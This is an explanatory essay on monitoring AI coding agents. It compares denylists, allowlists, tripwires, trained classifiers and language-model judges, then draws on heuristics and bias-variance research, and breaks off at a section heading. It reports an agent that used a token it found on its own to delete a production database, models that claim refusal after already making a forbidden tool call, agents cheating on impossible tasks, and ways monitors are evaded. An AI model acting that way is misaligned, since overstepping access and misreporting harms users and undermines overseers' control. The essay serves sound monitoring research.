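# Simple rules and trained classifiers as monitors of dangerous AI outputs

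## Monitors, rules and classifiers: the terms and the question

In AI safety, a monitor is a component that inspects what an AI system writes or is about to do, then allows, flags or blocks it. Some monitors are fixed rules, which are handwritten checks such as a list of forbidden words or a cap on spending. Their results follow from code and configuration, with nothing estimated from data. Other monitors are learned models. A trained classifier is fitted to labelled examples to score outputs as dangerous or harmless, while a language-model judge is a general language model instructed to decide whether an output or action is dangerous.

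Many of these monitors now watch coding agents, language models that do programming work by running commands on a real computer. This is partly because people are poor at this monitoring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one request was secretly a dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while a language-model judge stopped 89% of the same commands. This gap is very large, though it may be smaller in ordinary use because the testers had nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic sells the judge.

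Whether a learned monitor is also better than a simple rule is a separate question. Research on ecological rationality, the study of which decision strategies succeed in which environments and why, gives some reason to doubt it. Researchers have found conditions under which a simple rule that ignores most of the available information predicts better than a complex model. Do those conditions hold when predicting whether an AI system's next output is dangerous?

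### One command, five monitors

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion also erased the backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

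The hosting company, Railway, published the command. As Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes it, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and ran `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, with that token and an instruction named `volumeDelete`. The token happened to carry the widest access Railway offers. Railway's server did what it would have done for any deployment script with a valid token, and deleted the volume at once. (Railway later recovered the data, and it now holds every such deletion for 48 hours.)

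Suppose a monitor had inspected that command before it ran.

A **denylist** is a list of forbidden strings, patterns or actions, and everything else is allowed. A denylist for shell commands might well forbid `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. The PocketOS command doesn't contain `rm`, so it passes. An entry for `volumeDelete` would have stopped it, but someone would have had to think of adding that entry beforehand. An entry for `curl` would also have stopped it, but would have blocked a lot of ordinary work too.

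An **allowlist** is a list of permitted actions, tools or destinations. The monitor blocks anything else or sends it for review. If the list holds only test runs and commands that read files, the `curl` call is held until a person reviews it. If the list holds network destinations, the call goes through only if Railway's address is on it, and a company that deploys to Railway has reason to include it.

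A **tripwire** is an alarm on an event that should never occur in legitimate use, such as the use of a planted fake credential. If the agent had picked up a fake token while looking for a way past the mismatch, the alarm would have been immediate and almost certainly correct. But the token it picked up was real, and a real token does not trigger a tripwire.

The trained classifier would give the command a score. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a text classifier that passes an output *y* if its predicted probability of harm *B(y)* is at or below a threshold *τ*, and withholds it otherwise. The score depends on the labelled examples used to train *B*. Deployment scripts often send authenticated requests of nearly the same form as this command, so a classifier trained on many of those and few destructive ones could easily score it as harmless.

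The language-model judge would receive both the command and the user's request, and could compare them. The user wanted something done in staging, and nobody had mentioned deleting a volume. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a very similar episode from the company's own incident log, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. It lists this as something the judge exists to block. (Anthropic calls this component a classifier, but it is a prompted general model, so by the definitions above it is a judge.) The judge might still let the command through. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

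### Monitoring what a system says and what it does

All five monitors above inspect actions, but many monitors inspect text instead, such as the answer in a chat window or an agent's report on its own work. A model can refuse a request in text and still carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested for this in six models that had tools for querying records and exporting documents. It scored the tool calls with fixed rules rather than a judge's opinion, and identified refusals in the text by matching word patterns. Every model sometimes declined a request in its final message after already making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, and a monitor reading only the final message would have recorded all 219 cases as refusals. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a later test with 2,304 prompts,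 found that in the worst cases 66% of the requests a model had refused in chat did not get a matching refusal when it had tools.

Text can still be useful evidence. *Truthgate* (2026) gave coding agents impossible tasks and looked for cheating. A language-model judge caught all 55 cheats, whether it saw the full record of the agent's work or only the agent's final report. The reports were enough because the agents admitted to cheating in them, as a hand check of 46 cheats confirmed in all 46 cases. Monitoring text works well as long as the text is candid, but Anthropic does not rely on that. It removes the agent's own messages from its judge's input so that the agent cannot persuade the judge.

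### Counting errors

A monitor can fail by flagging something harmless or by passing something dangerous, and five measures describe how often it does either. The table applies the error rates Anthropic published for its judge (17% of dangerous actions missed, 0.4% of harmless ones blocked) to 10,000 hypothetical actions, of which 100 are assumed to be dangerous to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
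|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

- **Base rate**: the share of all cases that are in fact dangerous. 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Miss rate**: the share of dangerous cases that the monitor lets through. 17 of 100, or 17%.
- **Recall**: one minus the miss rate, so 83%.
- **False-positive rate**: the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. 40 of 9,900, or 0.4%.
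- **Precision**: the share of the monitor's alarms that are correct. 83 of 123, or 67%.

Precision depends on both the monitor and the base rate. If dangerous outputs were much rarer than 1%, most of this judge's alarms would be false.

A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, ran hosted models that check each proposed tool call against a set of written rules. When the rules were one-sentence definitions, one of the models, Jev 1.14, had a false-positive rate of 2.49% per rule. But a developer would notice the rate per action, which was much higher because each action faced 23 rules and any one of them could raise an alarm. Of 252 harmless actions, 77 (30.6%) set off at least one alarm.

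A monitor's error rates are measured on a test set, and two things can make them wrong in use. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases a monitor was built on and the cases it is used on. **Evasion** is a change made to a dangerous output so that the monitor passes it, even though the output is still harmful. Shift can happen without an adversary. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) translated users' requests for a trained monitor named ShieldAgent, whose documented training data is in English. Putting the request in Swahili changed 12.1% of ShieldAgent's verdicts, while harmless rewording changed only 1.6%. Shift doesn't always make a monitor worse. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and fewer in Swahili, while its recall held.

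### What each side has going for it

People who favour rules point out that they are predictable, quick to run and open to audit. OpenAI's *Rules* documents the command rules in its coding agent Codex. Each rule specifies the opening words of a command and whether to allow it, ask about it or forbid it. The rule's author can attach examples that must match and examples that must not, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will do. Rules also take little time to run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) timed a monitor that makes no model calls at a median of 7 microseconds per task, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time for the agent's own work. Persuasive text has no effect on a pattern match, whereas OpenAI's red-teamers misled its judge into approving commands, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the judge is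 "not a deterministic security guarantee".

The case for learned monitors is that the danger of a command often depends on its context. Pushing code to a private repository is routine, but the same push to a public one may be a leak. A user who asks an agent to "clean up my branches" has not given it permission to delete everybody else's. A rule that matches only the command cannot tell these cases apart, but a judge that also sees the request may be able to. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the Codex judge denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, and approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox (the restricted area in which the agent may otherwise work freely). They acknowledge that the system "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Rules also have less of an advantage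 in speed and cost than they used to. With fuller rule texts, the model in Beno's study answered in a median of 120 milliseconds, at 46 cents per thousand requests.

A system can use both rules and classifiers. Claude Code applies its permission rules first and passes the remaining cases to the judge. Someone still has to choose which decisions the rules should handle.

### Four differences under one name

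*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitors against prompts that trick a model into misbehaving, sorts these monitors by technique into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based. Most people have this sorting in mind when they argue about rules and classifiers. It combines four separate questions, and the answer to one does not always predict the answers to the others.

Monitors differ in how much of them is estimated from data, from nothing in a denylist to nearly everything in a trained classifier. A judge is harder to classify, because its weights come from an enormous amount of general text but people write its instructions. Anthropic's judges come with more than twenty written rules on what to block. Beno's system is even more mixed. People write the rules, a learned model scores each action against each rule, and fixed code turns the scores into a decision. Adding written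 examples and counterexamples to the definitions raised Jev's recall from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. The test cases were synthetic and Beno's company sells such a system, but recall rose on all 23 models in the comparison. Because a learned monitor got much better when people wrote its rules more carefully, it is hard to say how much of its performance comes from the rules and how much from the learned model.

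**Does the monitor work on wording or on effects?** Claude Code's command rules match text. Anthropic says in its documentation that a rule against `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, and it calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Matching text can also cause false alarms. An early rule in *Truthgate* flagged a variable named `nc` because `nc is` also the name of a networking program. A sandbox also applies fixed rules, but it works on effects, so its weaknesses are largely different. The operating system blocks the write or the connection itself, and according to a University of Vermont guide, this boundary holds whatever the command does.

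A denylist lets unfamiliar cases through, and an allowlist stops them. OpenAI (2026) uses both for its own agents' network access, allowing some destinations, blocking others, and requesting approval for any domain on neither list. Learned monitors also have a default, set by the threshold or the instructions, but it is easier to overlook. Anthropic's judge works in two stages, and the quick first stage is prompted to err on the side of blocking. That stage alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reduces this to the 0.4% in the table, but also lets more of the dangerous actions through.

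**Is the verdict repeatable?** A trained model with fixed weights can be exactly repeatable, although people often treat repeatability as what separates rules from models. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a model for advising students that by design always gives the same answer to the same input. Language-model judges differ widely in how repeatable they are. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran judges on identical inputs and found that one changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts and another 5–10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a rate of 13.6% for two small, older models, but they had to choose between answers of almost equal quality, which is about as hard as the task gets. In a safety setting, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) had a judge grade the same outputs five times, and it gave the same grade all five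 times on 98.67% of them.

Some of this variation is deliberate random sampling, which an operator can switch off. The rest arises because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the addition is done first and 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to servers that group requests differently as traffic rises and falls, which changes that order. Engineers can fix this, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly.

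When a rule beats a classifier, any of the four may be responsible. Suppose a list of permitted network destinations stops more data leaks than a judge does. The list may do so because it acts on the connection, or because it blocks any destination not on it. Either would be an excellent reason to install the list, but wouldn't show that estimating less from data leads to better predictions. The research on simple rules is only about estimation, so a clean test would give a simple rule and a fitted model the same information and the same default, then compare their errors on new cases.

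Comparisons of real monitors are seldom that clean, which can make classifiers look worse as well as better than they are. *Truthgate* compared its judge with fixed rules on 11 cheats. The judge caught all 11 and the rules caught one. But those rules used only the host computer's record, which the agent could not edit, so we can't tell from their score whether they failed because they were fixed or because the evidence of cheating was elsewhere. On a separate set of cheats scripted by people, the same kind of rules missed very few.

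## Why ignoring information can improve predictions

Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared how well simple rules and fitted models predict things like city populations and school dropout rates. The simple rules did surprisingly well. The explanation lies in how any model learns from limited data, so it may also apply to AI monitors, at least where data are limited.

### Three rules that leave things out

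Most of these studies use paired comparison, in which the task is to predict which of two objects scores higher on something unknown. In a monitoring version, a reviewer might have time to look at only one of two agent actions and want to pick the more dangerous one. The reviewer knows four yes-or-no facts, called cues, about each action: whether it uses a credential the agent found for itself, whether it deletes data, whether it touches the live system, and whether it goes beyond the user's request. Action A uses a found credential and shows no other warning sign. Action B deletes data on the live system.

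**Tallying** counts each action's warning signs and picks the action with more. B has two and A has one, so the reviewer looks at B. Tallying requires knowing each cue's direction (for example, that deleting data makes an action more dangerous) but not how much each cue matters.

**Take-the-best** ranks the cues and lets one of them decide. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break it into three steps:

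1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, highest first. A cue's validity is the number of correct predictions it makes, divided by the number of comparisons in which it makes a prediction at all.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decision rule: choose the option that this cue favours.

If the found credential is the most valid cue, take-the-best picks A and never checks the other three.

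The usual alternative to take-the-best is multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue from past cases and adds the weights up. Suppose the true weights, in the order above, are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A then scores 8 and B scores 6, which agrees with take-the-best. The two methods would agree on every possible pair, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Such weights are called noncompensatory. If the true weights are instead 4, 3, 2 and 1, B scores 5 and A scores 4, so take-the-best is wrong.

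The weights given to warning signs often hardly matter. If one action has every warning sign that another has, plus one more, it ranks as more dangerous under any sensible weighting. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, found that this pattern, a looser version of it, and noncompensatory weights (where less important cues cannot together outweigh a more important one) were all common in 51 natural data sets.

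A **fast-and-frugal tree** classifies single cases instead of comparing pairs, so it is closer to what a monitor does. It is a short series of yes-or-no questions, and at least one answer to each question classifies the case immediately. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives a medical example for patients with a heart attack. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the patient is at high risk. If not, and the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low. For older patients, the classification depends on whether the heart shows sinus tachycardia, an abnormally fast rhythm. The tree ignores most of what a hospital measures, yet it classified patients more accurately than some much more complex statistical methods.

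A monitor for a coding agent could have the same shape:

1. Does the action use a credential that the operator did not issue for this task? If yes, block it. If no, go on.
2. Does the action only read data? If yes, allow it. If no, go on.
3. Does the action touch the live system? If yes, block it. If no, allow it.

This tree would have stopped the PocketOS deletion at the first question, because the agent had found the token on its own. If the operator had issued that token, the tree would have caught the command at the third question. The order of the questions matters because, if the second question came first, the tree would let an agent read customer records with a stolen token.

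The hospital's tree has the advantage that a machine measures blood pressure. For this tree, somebody has to write code that decides whether a line of shell commands "only reads data", and that can be very hard. A tree makes it simpler to combine the answers but doesn't help to find them, which is often most of the work in monitoring.

Some simple rules are themselves learned from data. Take-the-best normally learns the order and direction of its cues from past cases, and the heart-attack tree was built from a statistical analysis of patient records. Most of this research therefore compares models that learn a little with models that learn a lot, and there is less evidence about rules that learn nothing.

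### What the comparisons found

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested these strategies on 20 data sets from biology, economics, sociology and other fields. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each strategy to half of the objects in a data set and then tested it on the other half, repeating the split 1,000 times. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages. ("Minimalist" is take-the-best with the cues in random order.)

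| Strategy | Cues looked up | Correct on the data it was fitted to | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell nine points on new ones. It had overfitted, learning chance patterns in its sample along with the real one. Take-the-best lost only four points and was the most accurate on new cases, while looking up fewer than a third as many cues.

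People often cite this result without mentioning that the cues in that table had all been reduced to yes or no, so a school's writing score counted only as high or low. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) gives the figures for the same test with the original measurements. Regression rises from 68% to 76%, and take-the-best rises from 71% to 76%. Much of regression's poor showing therefore arose because the experimenters discarded information before regression could use it. The tie is still surprising, because take-the-best stops at the first useful cue. With exact measurements, two objects almost always differ on the first cue, so take-the-best was predicting from little more than one number.

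Regression is also a weak comparison by the standards of machine learning. Chater and colleagues (2003) therefore compared take-the-best with a neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that predict from the most similar past cases. Each method had to judge which of two German cities has more people from nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether the city has an airport or a top-division football team. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the training set held up to 40% of the cities, and did worse when it held more. But the test cases included the training cases, which rewards a model for memorising. Brighton (2006) repeated the comparison with separate training and test cases. As Gigerenzer and Brighton report, take-the-best then beat every other method at every sample size, and an analysis of 20 data sets usually found the same result. In *The bias bias*, Brighton and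 Gigerenzer (2015) added a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, and take-the-best was the most accurate at nearly all sample sizes.

Those results come from one research group with a stake in the answer, and other comparisons favor simple rules less. *Learning From Small Samples*, by Şimşek and Buckmann, compared methods on 63 data sets. When trained on half of the objects, logistic regression (a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes) came first with 74.7% accuracy, take-the-best scored 74.3%, and tallying came last with 72.5%. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) added stronger learners, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Across 56 data sets, the simple rules were on average a few percentage points behind the best algorithm, but on many data sets a simple rule was the most accurate for at least some amounts of training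 data. Across the whole literature, simple rules seem to be nearly as accurate as more complex methods, and occasionally more accurate.

Retail managers often use a simple handwritten rule that treats a customer as lost after some fixed period without a purchase, such as nine months. Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) compared cutoffs that experienced managers recommended with a statistical model fitted to 40 weeks of transactions. According to Brighton and Gigerenzer, the managers' rule was right for 83% of clothing customers, compared with 75% for the model. The rule was also more accurate for airline customers (77% compared with 74%), and the two tied at 77% for music customers.

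Katsikopoulos and colleagues also asked ordinary people which way each cue pointed in 10 of the data sets, for example whether cities with more unemployment have more homelessness. They then ran take-the-best on those intuitions. In most of the 10, it did as well as it would be expected to after learning a cue order from half of the objects. People's intuitions about direction substituted for a good deal of data, which is encouraging for anyone who has to write a monitor before the first incident.

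### Bias, variance and the number of cases

Statisticians divide a model's expected error on new cases into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we drew many samples from the same source and fitted the model afresh to each, the fitted models would differ. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of these models. Variance is how widely they scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict.

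A flexible model usually has low bias and high variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with a simulated town whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They fitted curves to samples of 30 noisy readings. A tenth-degree curve can take the right shape, which a quadratic can't do however much data it gets. The quadratic still predicted better, because the tenth-degree curve changed so much from one sample to the next.

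The arithmetic is easiest with a single number to learn. Suppose a monitor needs the average severity of some type of action, on a scale where individual cases scatter around that average with standard deviation *σ*. An engineer writes down a guess that is wrong by *b*. The guess ignores the data, so its variance is zero and its expected squared error is *b*². A colleague averages *n* labelled cases instead. That estimate has no bias, but its variance is *σ*²/*n*. Noise affects both equally and drops out. The guess is better whenever

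*b*² < *σ*²/*n*, or equivalently *n* < *σ*²/*b*².

With *σ* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the cutoff is 1/0.04, or 25 cases. With 10 cases, the average has an expected squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the guess. With 100 cases, the average's error falls to 0.01, while the guess's error is still 0.04.

Ignoring the data helps only someone who already roughly knows the answer. Suppose the unknown number is the share of actions that are dangerous, and its true value is 1%, so that *σ*² is 0.01 × 0.99. An engineer who guesses 1.1% will, on average, be more accurate than a colleague who estimates the share by counting, until the colleague has about 9,900 labelled actions. If the engineer guesses 2%, the colleague needs only 99 to catch up.

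This also explains why learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training cases, can cross. Adding cases reduces variance but not the bias built into a rule. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed data on house prices and found that take-the-best was more accurate than regression with 20 training cases but less accurate with 100. In Şimşek and Buckmann's study, tallying was generally the most accurate method on very small samples but fell to last place as the samples grew.

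Simple rules predict well after few examples because they have little to learn. Take a cue that points the right way in 70% of comparisons. A learner who has seen one comparison will get the cue's direction right with probability 0.7. The chance of deciding the next comparison correctly is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, which is 83% of the accuracy the cue would give if its direction were known. Şimşek and Buckmann show that 83% is the minimum, and that this percentage is higher for both stronger and weaker cues. The cues' directions also matter much more than their order. In Katsikopoulos and colleagues' simulations with 10 or fewer training objects, take-the-best's accuracy barely depended on whether it had the cues in the right order.

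The same reasoning accounts for the conditions under which tallying does well. Einhorn and Hogarth worked these out in 1975, and Gigerenzer and Brighton list three:

- The outcome is hard to predict, with a linear model explaining at most half of its variation. Noisy outcomes make for noisy weights.
- There are 10 or fewer cases for each cue, so every weight rests on little evidence.
- The cues are correlated. Regression then struggles to tell which of two overlapping cues deserves the credit, while a rule that counts both loses little by getting the split wrong.

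A model with fewer parameters often has less variance, but a close relative of take-the-best shows that this isn't always true. The "greedy" version works out each cue's validity only on the comparisons that earlier cues left undecided. It has exactly as many parameters as the original and fits known data at least as well. On the German cities it predicted worse than the original, and about as well as the neural network and the decision trees. The original gained by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. In an artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built with uncorrelated, noncompensatory cues, the greedy version predicted better, even though the original had no bias there. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, accordingly calls a rule ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of a particular environment.

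### Is it the ignoring that helps?

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can beat regression and reject the usual moral. Their argument starts from ridge regression, a standard cure for overfitting. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *θ*‖*w*‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the training cases, where *X* holds the cues and *y* the outcomes. The second term penalizes large weights, and *θ* sets the strength of the penalty. When *θ* = 0, this is ordinary regression. The penalty is mathematically the same as a prior, which here is the belief, before seeing the data, that the weights are probably small.

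Suppose the modeller also fixes each cue's direction in advance. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and towards equality with one another. Only relative weights matter when comparing two options, so in the limit of an infinitely strong prior, regression becomes tallying, which just counts cues. A different prior, which suppresses information about correlations between cues, leads to take-the-best in the same way.

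On a scale from simple rules to ordinary regression, the best setting was somewhere in between on all 20 of Czerlinski's data sets, at every training size the researchers tried. The example with one unknown number shows why. At 25 cases, the guess and the average each have an expected squared error of 0.04, but a half-and-half mixture of them has an error of 0.02. The best mixture has an error of 0.029 at 10 cases and 0.008 at 100, in both cases lower than either the guess or the average alone.

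In the same paper, ordinary regression beat tallying when both methods were given the cue directions from the start. This finding gets less attention than the first but may matter more for monitors. Regression had lost earlier partly because it got cue directions wrong, which is an avoidable mistake. An engineer who knows that deleting data is riskier than reading it can build that knowledge into either a rule or a classifier.

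Parpart and colleagues, however, found the best prior strength by looking at results on test cases, whereas someone building a monitor has to choose it beforehand, perhaps from a handful of examples. The best mixture likewise depends on the size of *b*, which nobody knows exactly. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) offers a more principled defence of stopping early. It proves that an agent unsure how reliable its cues are should consult them in order of validity and stop after a certain number, and that under a further condition on the validities it makes the same choices as take-the-best. A numerical check of 26,696 decisions found no mismatches. But "should" here means minimising expected free energy, the quantity agents minimise in the theory of active inference. That is a different target from predictive accuracy, so the proof doesn't overturn the earlier result.

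The objection is more useful to someone building a monitor than the original claim. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a regression that shrinks its weights towards a simple rule's answer instead of towards zero. A monitor built this way would start as a handwritten rule and become more like an ordinary classifier as labelled cases were added, with little difference left after thousands of cases.

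### Does any of this apply to very large models?

The models in these studies have a dozen or so weights, while a language model has billions. According to classical statistical theory, a model with far more weights than training cases should overfit badly, but in practice such models often predict very well.

Part of the explanation is a pattern that machine-learning researchers call double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts. The error peaks at around the size where the model can just fit every training case exactly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. In linear models the reason is fairly clear. At the peak, only one setting of the weights fits all the training cases exactly, and those weights may be extreme. A larger model has many such settings, and the usual training methods settle on the one with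 the smallest weights. Ridge regression approaches the same setting as its penalty shrinks to zero. A large model can therefore behave as if it had a prior favoring small weights, even though nobody specified one.

The error formula still holds, but counting parameters is not a reliable way to judge variance, as the greedy version of take-the-best had already suggested. Having little data is therefore a weak reason, in general, to choose a small model, although a large classifier trained from random starting weights on 50 examples is still likely to perform very badly.

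Pretraining makes a bigger difference. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before it sees a labelled example of a dangerous action, so it starts with a strong prior that came from data instead of from an engineer. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses language models as a source of priors. It has a language model generate prediction tasks, trains a second model on them, and compares the second model's choices with people's in paired comparisons. This is only indirect evidence about monitoring, because the comparison is with human decisions. Still, it suggests that text contains a good deal of the knowledge a good simple rule depends on, namely which cues tend to go with which outcomes.

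The standard argument for simple rules, that learned models overfit small samples, applies with full force to a classifier trained from scratch, with less force to a pretrained model that engineers adjust on a few hundred examples, and hardly at all to a prompted language-model judge. Variance, in the formula, is how much a model would change if its builders had drawn a different sample of labelled cases. A judge fitted to no labelled cases would not change at all. Statistically, it resembles the engineer's fixed guess more than it resembles the colleague's average, so a rule has to be the better guess to beat it on prediction. The judge's error on the monitoring task is bias, plus any variation between runs on the same input, though builders bring some variance back if they keep revising the instructions until the judge passes their test set.

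### Which monitors are short of cases

Some monitoring problems come with plenty of labelled data. Users send chat services large numbers of insults, spam and well-known trick prompts every day, and reviewers can label thousands of them. With that much data, a simple rule's low variance gives it little advantage, and its bias will cause noticeable errors.

Developers have many examples of harmless actions by agents but few of dangerous ones. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping with which to measure how often its judge missed them. A week-old attack has a few examples at best, and a company's internal tools may have no incident history. A classifier that treats each word in a command as a possible cue has thousands of cues, so 52 dangerous cases fall far short of 10 per cue. Developers can generate synthetic incidents to fill the gap, but these may differ from real ones, which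 is a problem of distribution shift.

Scarcity is only one of the conditions that favor simple rules, and the others apply less clearly to monitoring. Simple rules gain most when outcomes are noisy. Careful reviewers might well disagree about whether some chemistry advice would help a poisoner, so labels of that kind are noisy. But whether a command deletes a storage volume is close to certain once the monitor knows what the command does. The difficult part is getting the facts, and a rule that ignores facts has no particular advantage there.

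Paired comparison is also scored differently from monitoring. One of the two objects is nearly always larger, so base rates aren't a concern, and both kinds of mistake count the same. A monitor judges one action at a time, and if 1% of actions are dangerous, a monitor that allows everything is 99% accurate but catches no dangerous ones. Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression on yes-or-no cues can't be translated into a miss rate or a false-positive rate. Fast-and-frugal trees are the better precedent because they sort single cases and let their designer choose, at each question, whether to risk a miss or a false positive.

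A pretrained judge usually has enough data about what commands do and which kinds of action tend to cause harm, but it can have far too little information about the place where it works. For example, public text won't include the fact that one company's storage volume named `staging-2` in fact holds live customer records. An operator who knows this can add it to a fixed rule or to the judge's instructions in one line.

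## What changing conditions do to rules and to trained models

Most of the tests in the previous section split one data set at random, so the new cases came from the same source as the old ones. When monitors are put to use, the source usually changes. For example, a company may tune a monitor on last year's agent and run it on this year's. Supporters of simple rules expect them to do especially well under such changes, and they base much of their case on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921.

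### Risk and uncertainty

Risk, in Knight's sense, can be calculated. *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* (Mousavi and Gigerenzer, 2017) gives two ways to do this. The odds for a die follow from how it is made, and an insurer can calculate the odds of death from a table of past deaths. Under uncertainty, people don't know all the options, all their consequences, or the probabilities. The chance that an agent's command will delete files is a risk, because an operator can count past deletions. Nobody can list everything a newly released agent might do with a tool that no agent has had before, so its behavior with that tool is uncertain.

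Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, argue that statistics is the right tool for risk, and that uncertainty requires simple rules that are robust rather than optimal. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, call this the unstable-world principle. They support it partly with Sherden's 1998 review of economic forecasts. Economists predicted government spending, which is very stable, better than simple rules did. They did worse than simple rules on interest rates, which are volatile, and about as well on economic growth.

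The definition of uncertainty doesn't establish the principle by itself. If nobody can calculate the best policy, neither a fitted model nor a simple rule is optimal, and either could be closer to the truth. The definition is also very broad. Mousavi and Gigerenzer include problems that are merely too large to compute, such as chess, while Katsikopoulos and colleagues list chess among the big successes of complex models. The uncertainty that matters here is the kind a flu forecaster faces, because a new virus may well appear, whereas the pieces in chess never change.

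### When the true value moves

As before, the engineer's guess at an average severity is wrong by *b*, and the colleague averages *n* labelled cases with standard deviation *σ*. Suppose the true average shifts by a random amount *s* before anyone uses either estimate. The shift has mean zero and variance *τ*², and is unrelated to the data.

The colleague's error is now the old sampling error minus *s*. Squaring this gives the squared sampling error, which averages *σ*²/*n*, the squared shift, which averages *τ*², and a cross term that averages zero because the shift is as likely to help as to hurt. The same steps work for the engineer, so the expected squared errors are:

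- old average: *σ*²/*n* + *τ*²
- fixed guess: *b*² + *τ*²

The shift adds the same amount to both errors, so it doesn't change which is smaller. The guess is still better only if *b*² < *σ*²/*n*. The table shows the errors for *σ* = 1, *n* = 1,000, *b* = 0.2 and *τ* = 0.5.

| Estimate | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1,000 old cases | 0.001 | 0.251 |
| Engineer's guess, left as it was | 0.04 | 0.29 |
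| Guess about a quantity that doesn't move | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average of 1,000 cases of that quantity | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The guess had 40 times the error of the average before the shift, and has about 1.2 times the error after it. The colleague's 1,000 cases have lost nearly all their value, but the rule is still slightly less accurate than the average.

The engineer can beat the colleague by writing a new guess. If it is again within 0.2 of the truth, the error returns to 0.04. The colleague needs 25 new cases to match that, or about 21 if the estimate also gives the old average its proper weight. At one incident a month, that takes about two years. But if the engineer keeps the old guess, the colleague can beat it with four new cases.

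The engineer can also do better than the colleague by choosing a quantity that stays the same. Deleting the only copy of a customer's records does harm whichever model sends the command, whereas the share of `curl` calls that are harmful may change with every new model. A guess about a stable quantity has an error of 0.04, compared with 0.251 for the colleague's outdated average. But if the colleague estimated the stable quantity too, the error would be 0.001. The gain comes from picking a stable relation, which a fitted model can use as well as a rule can. People do have an advantage in picking one, because an engineer often knows why a pattern holds, while data from a single period can't show which of its patterns will last.

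### Last week's flu against Google's

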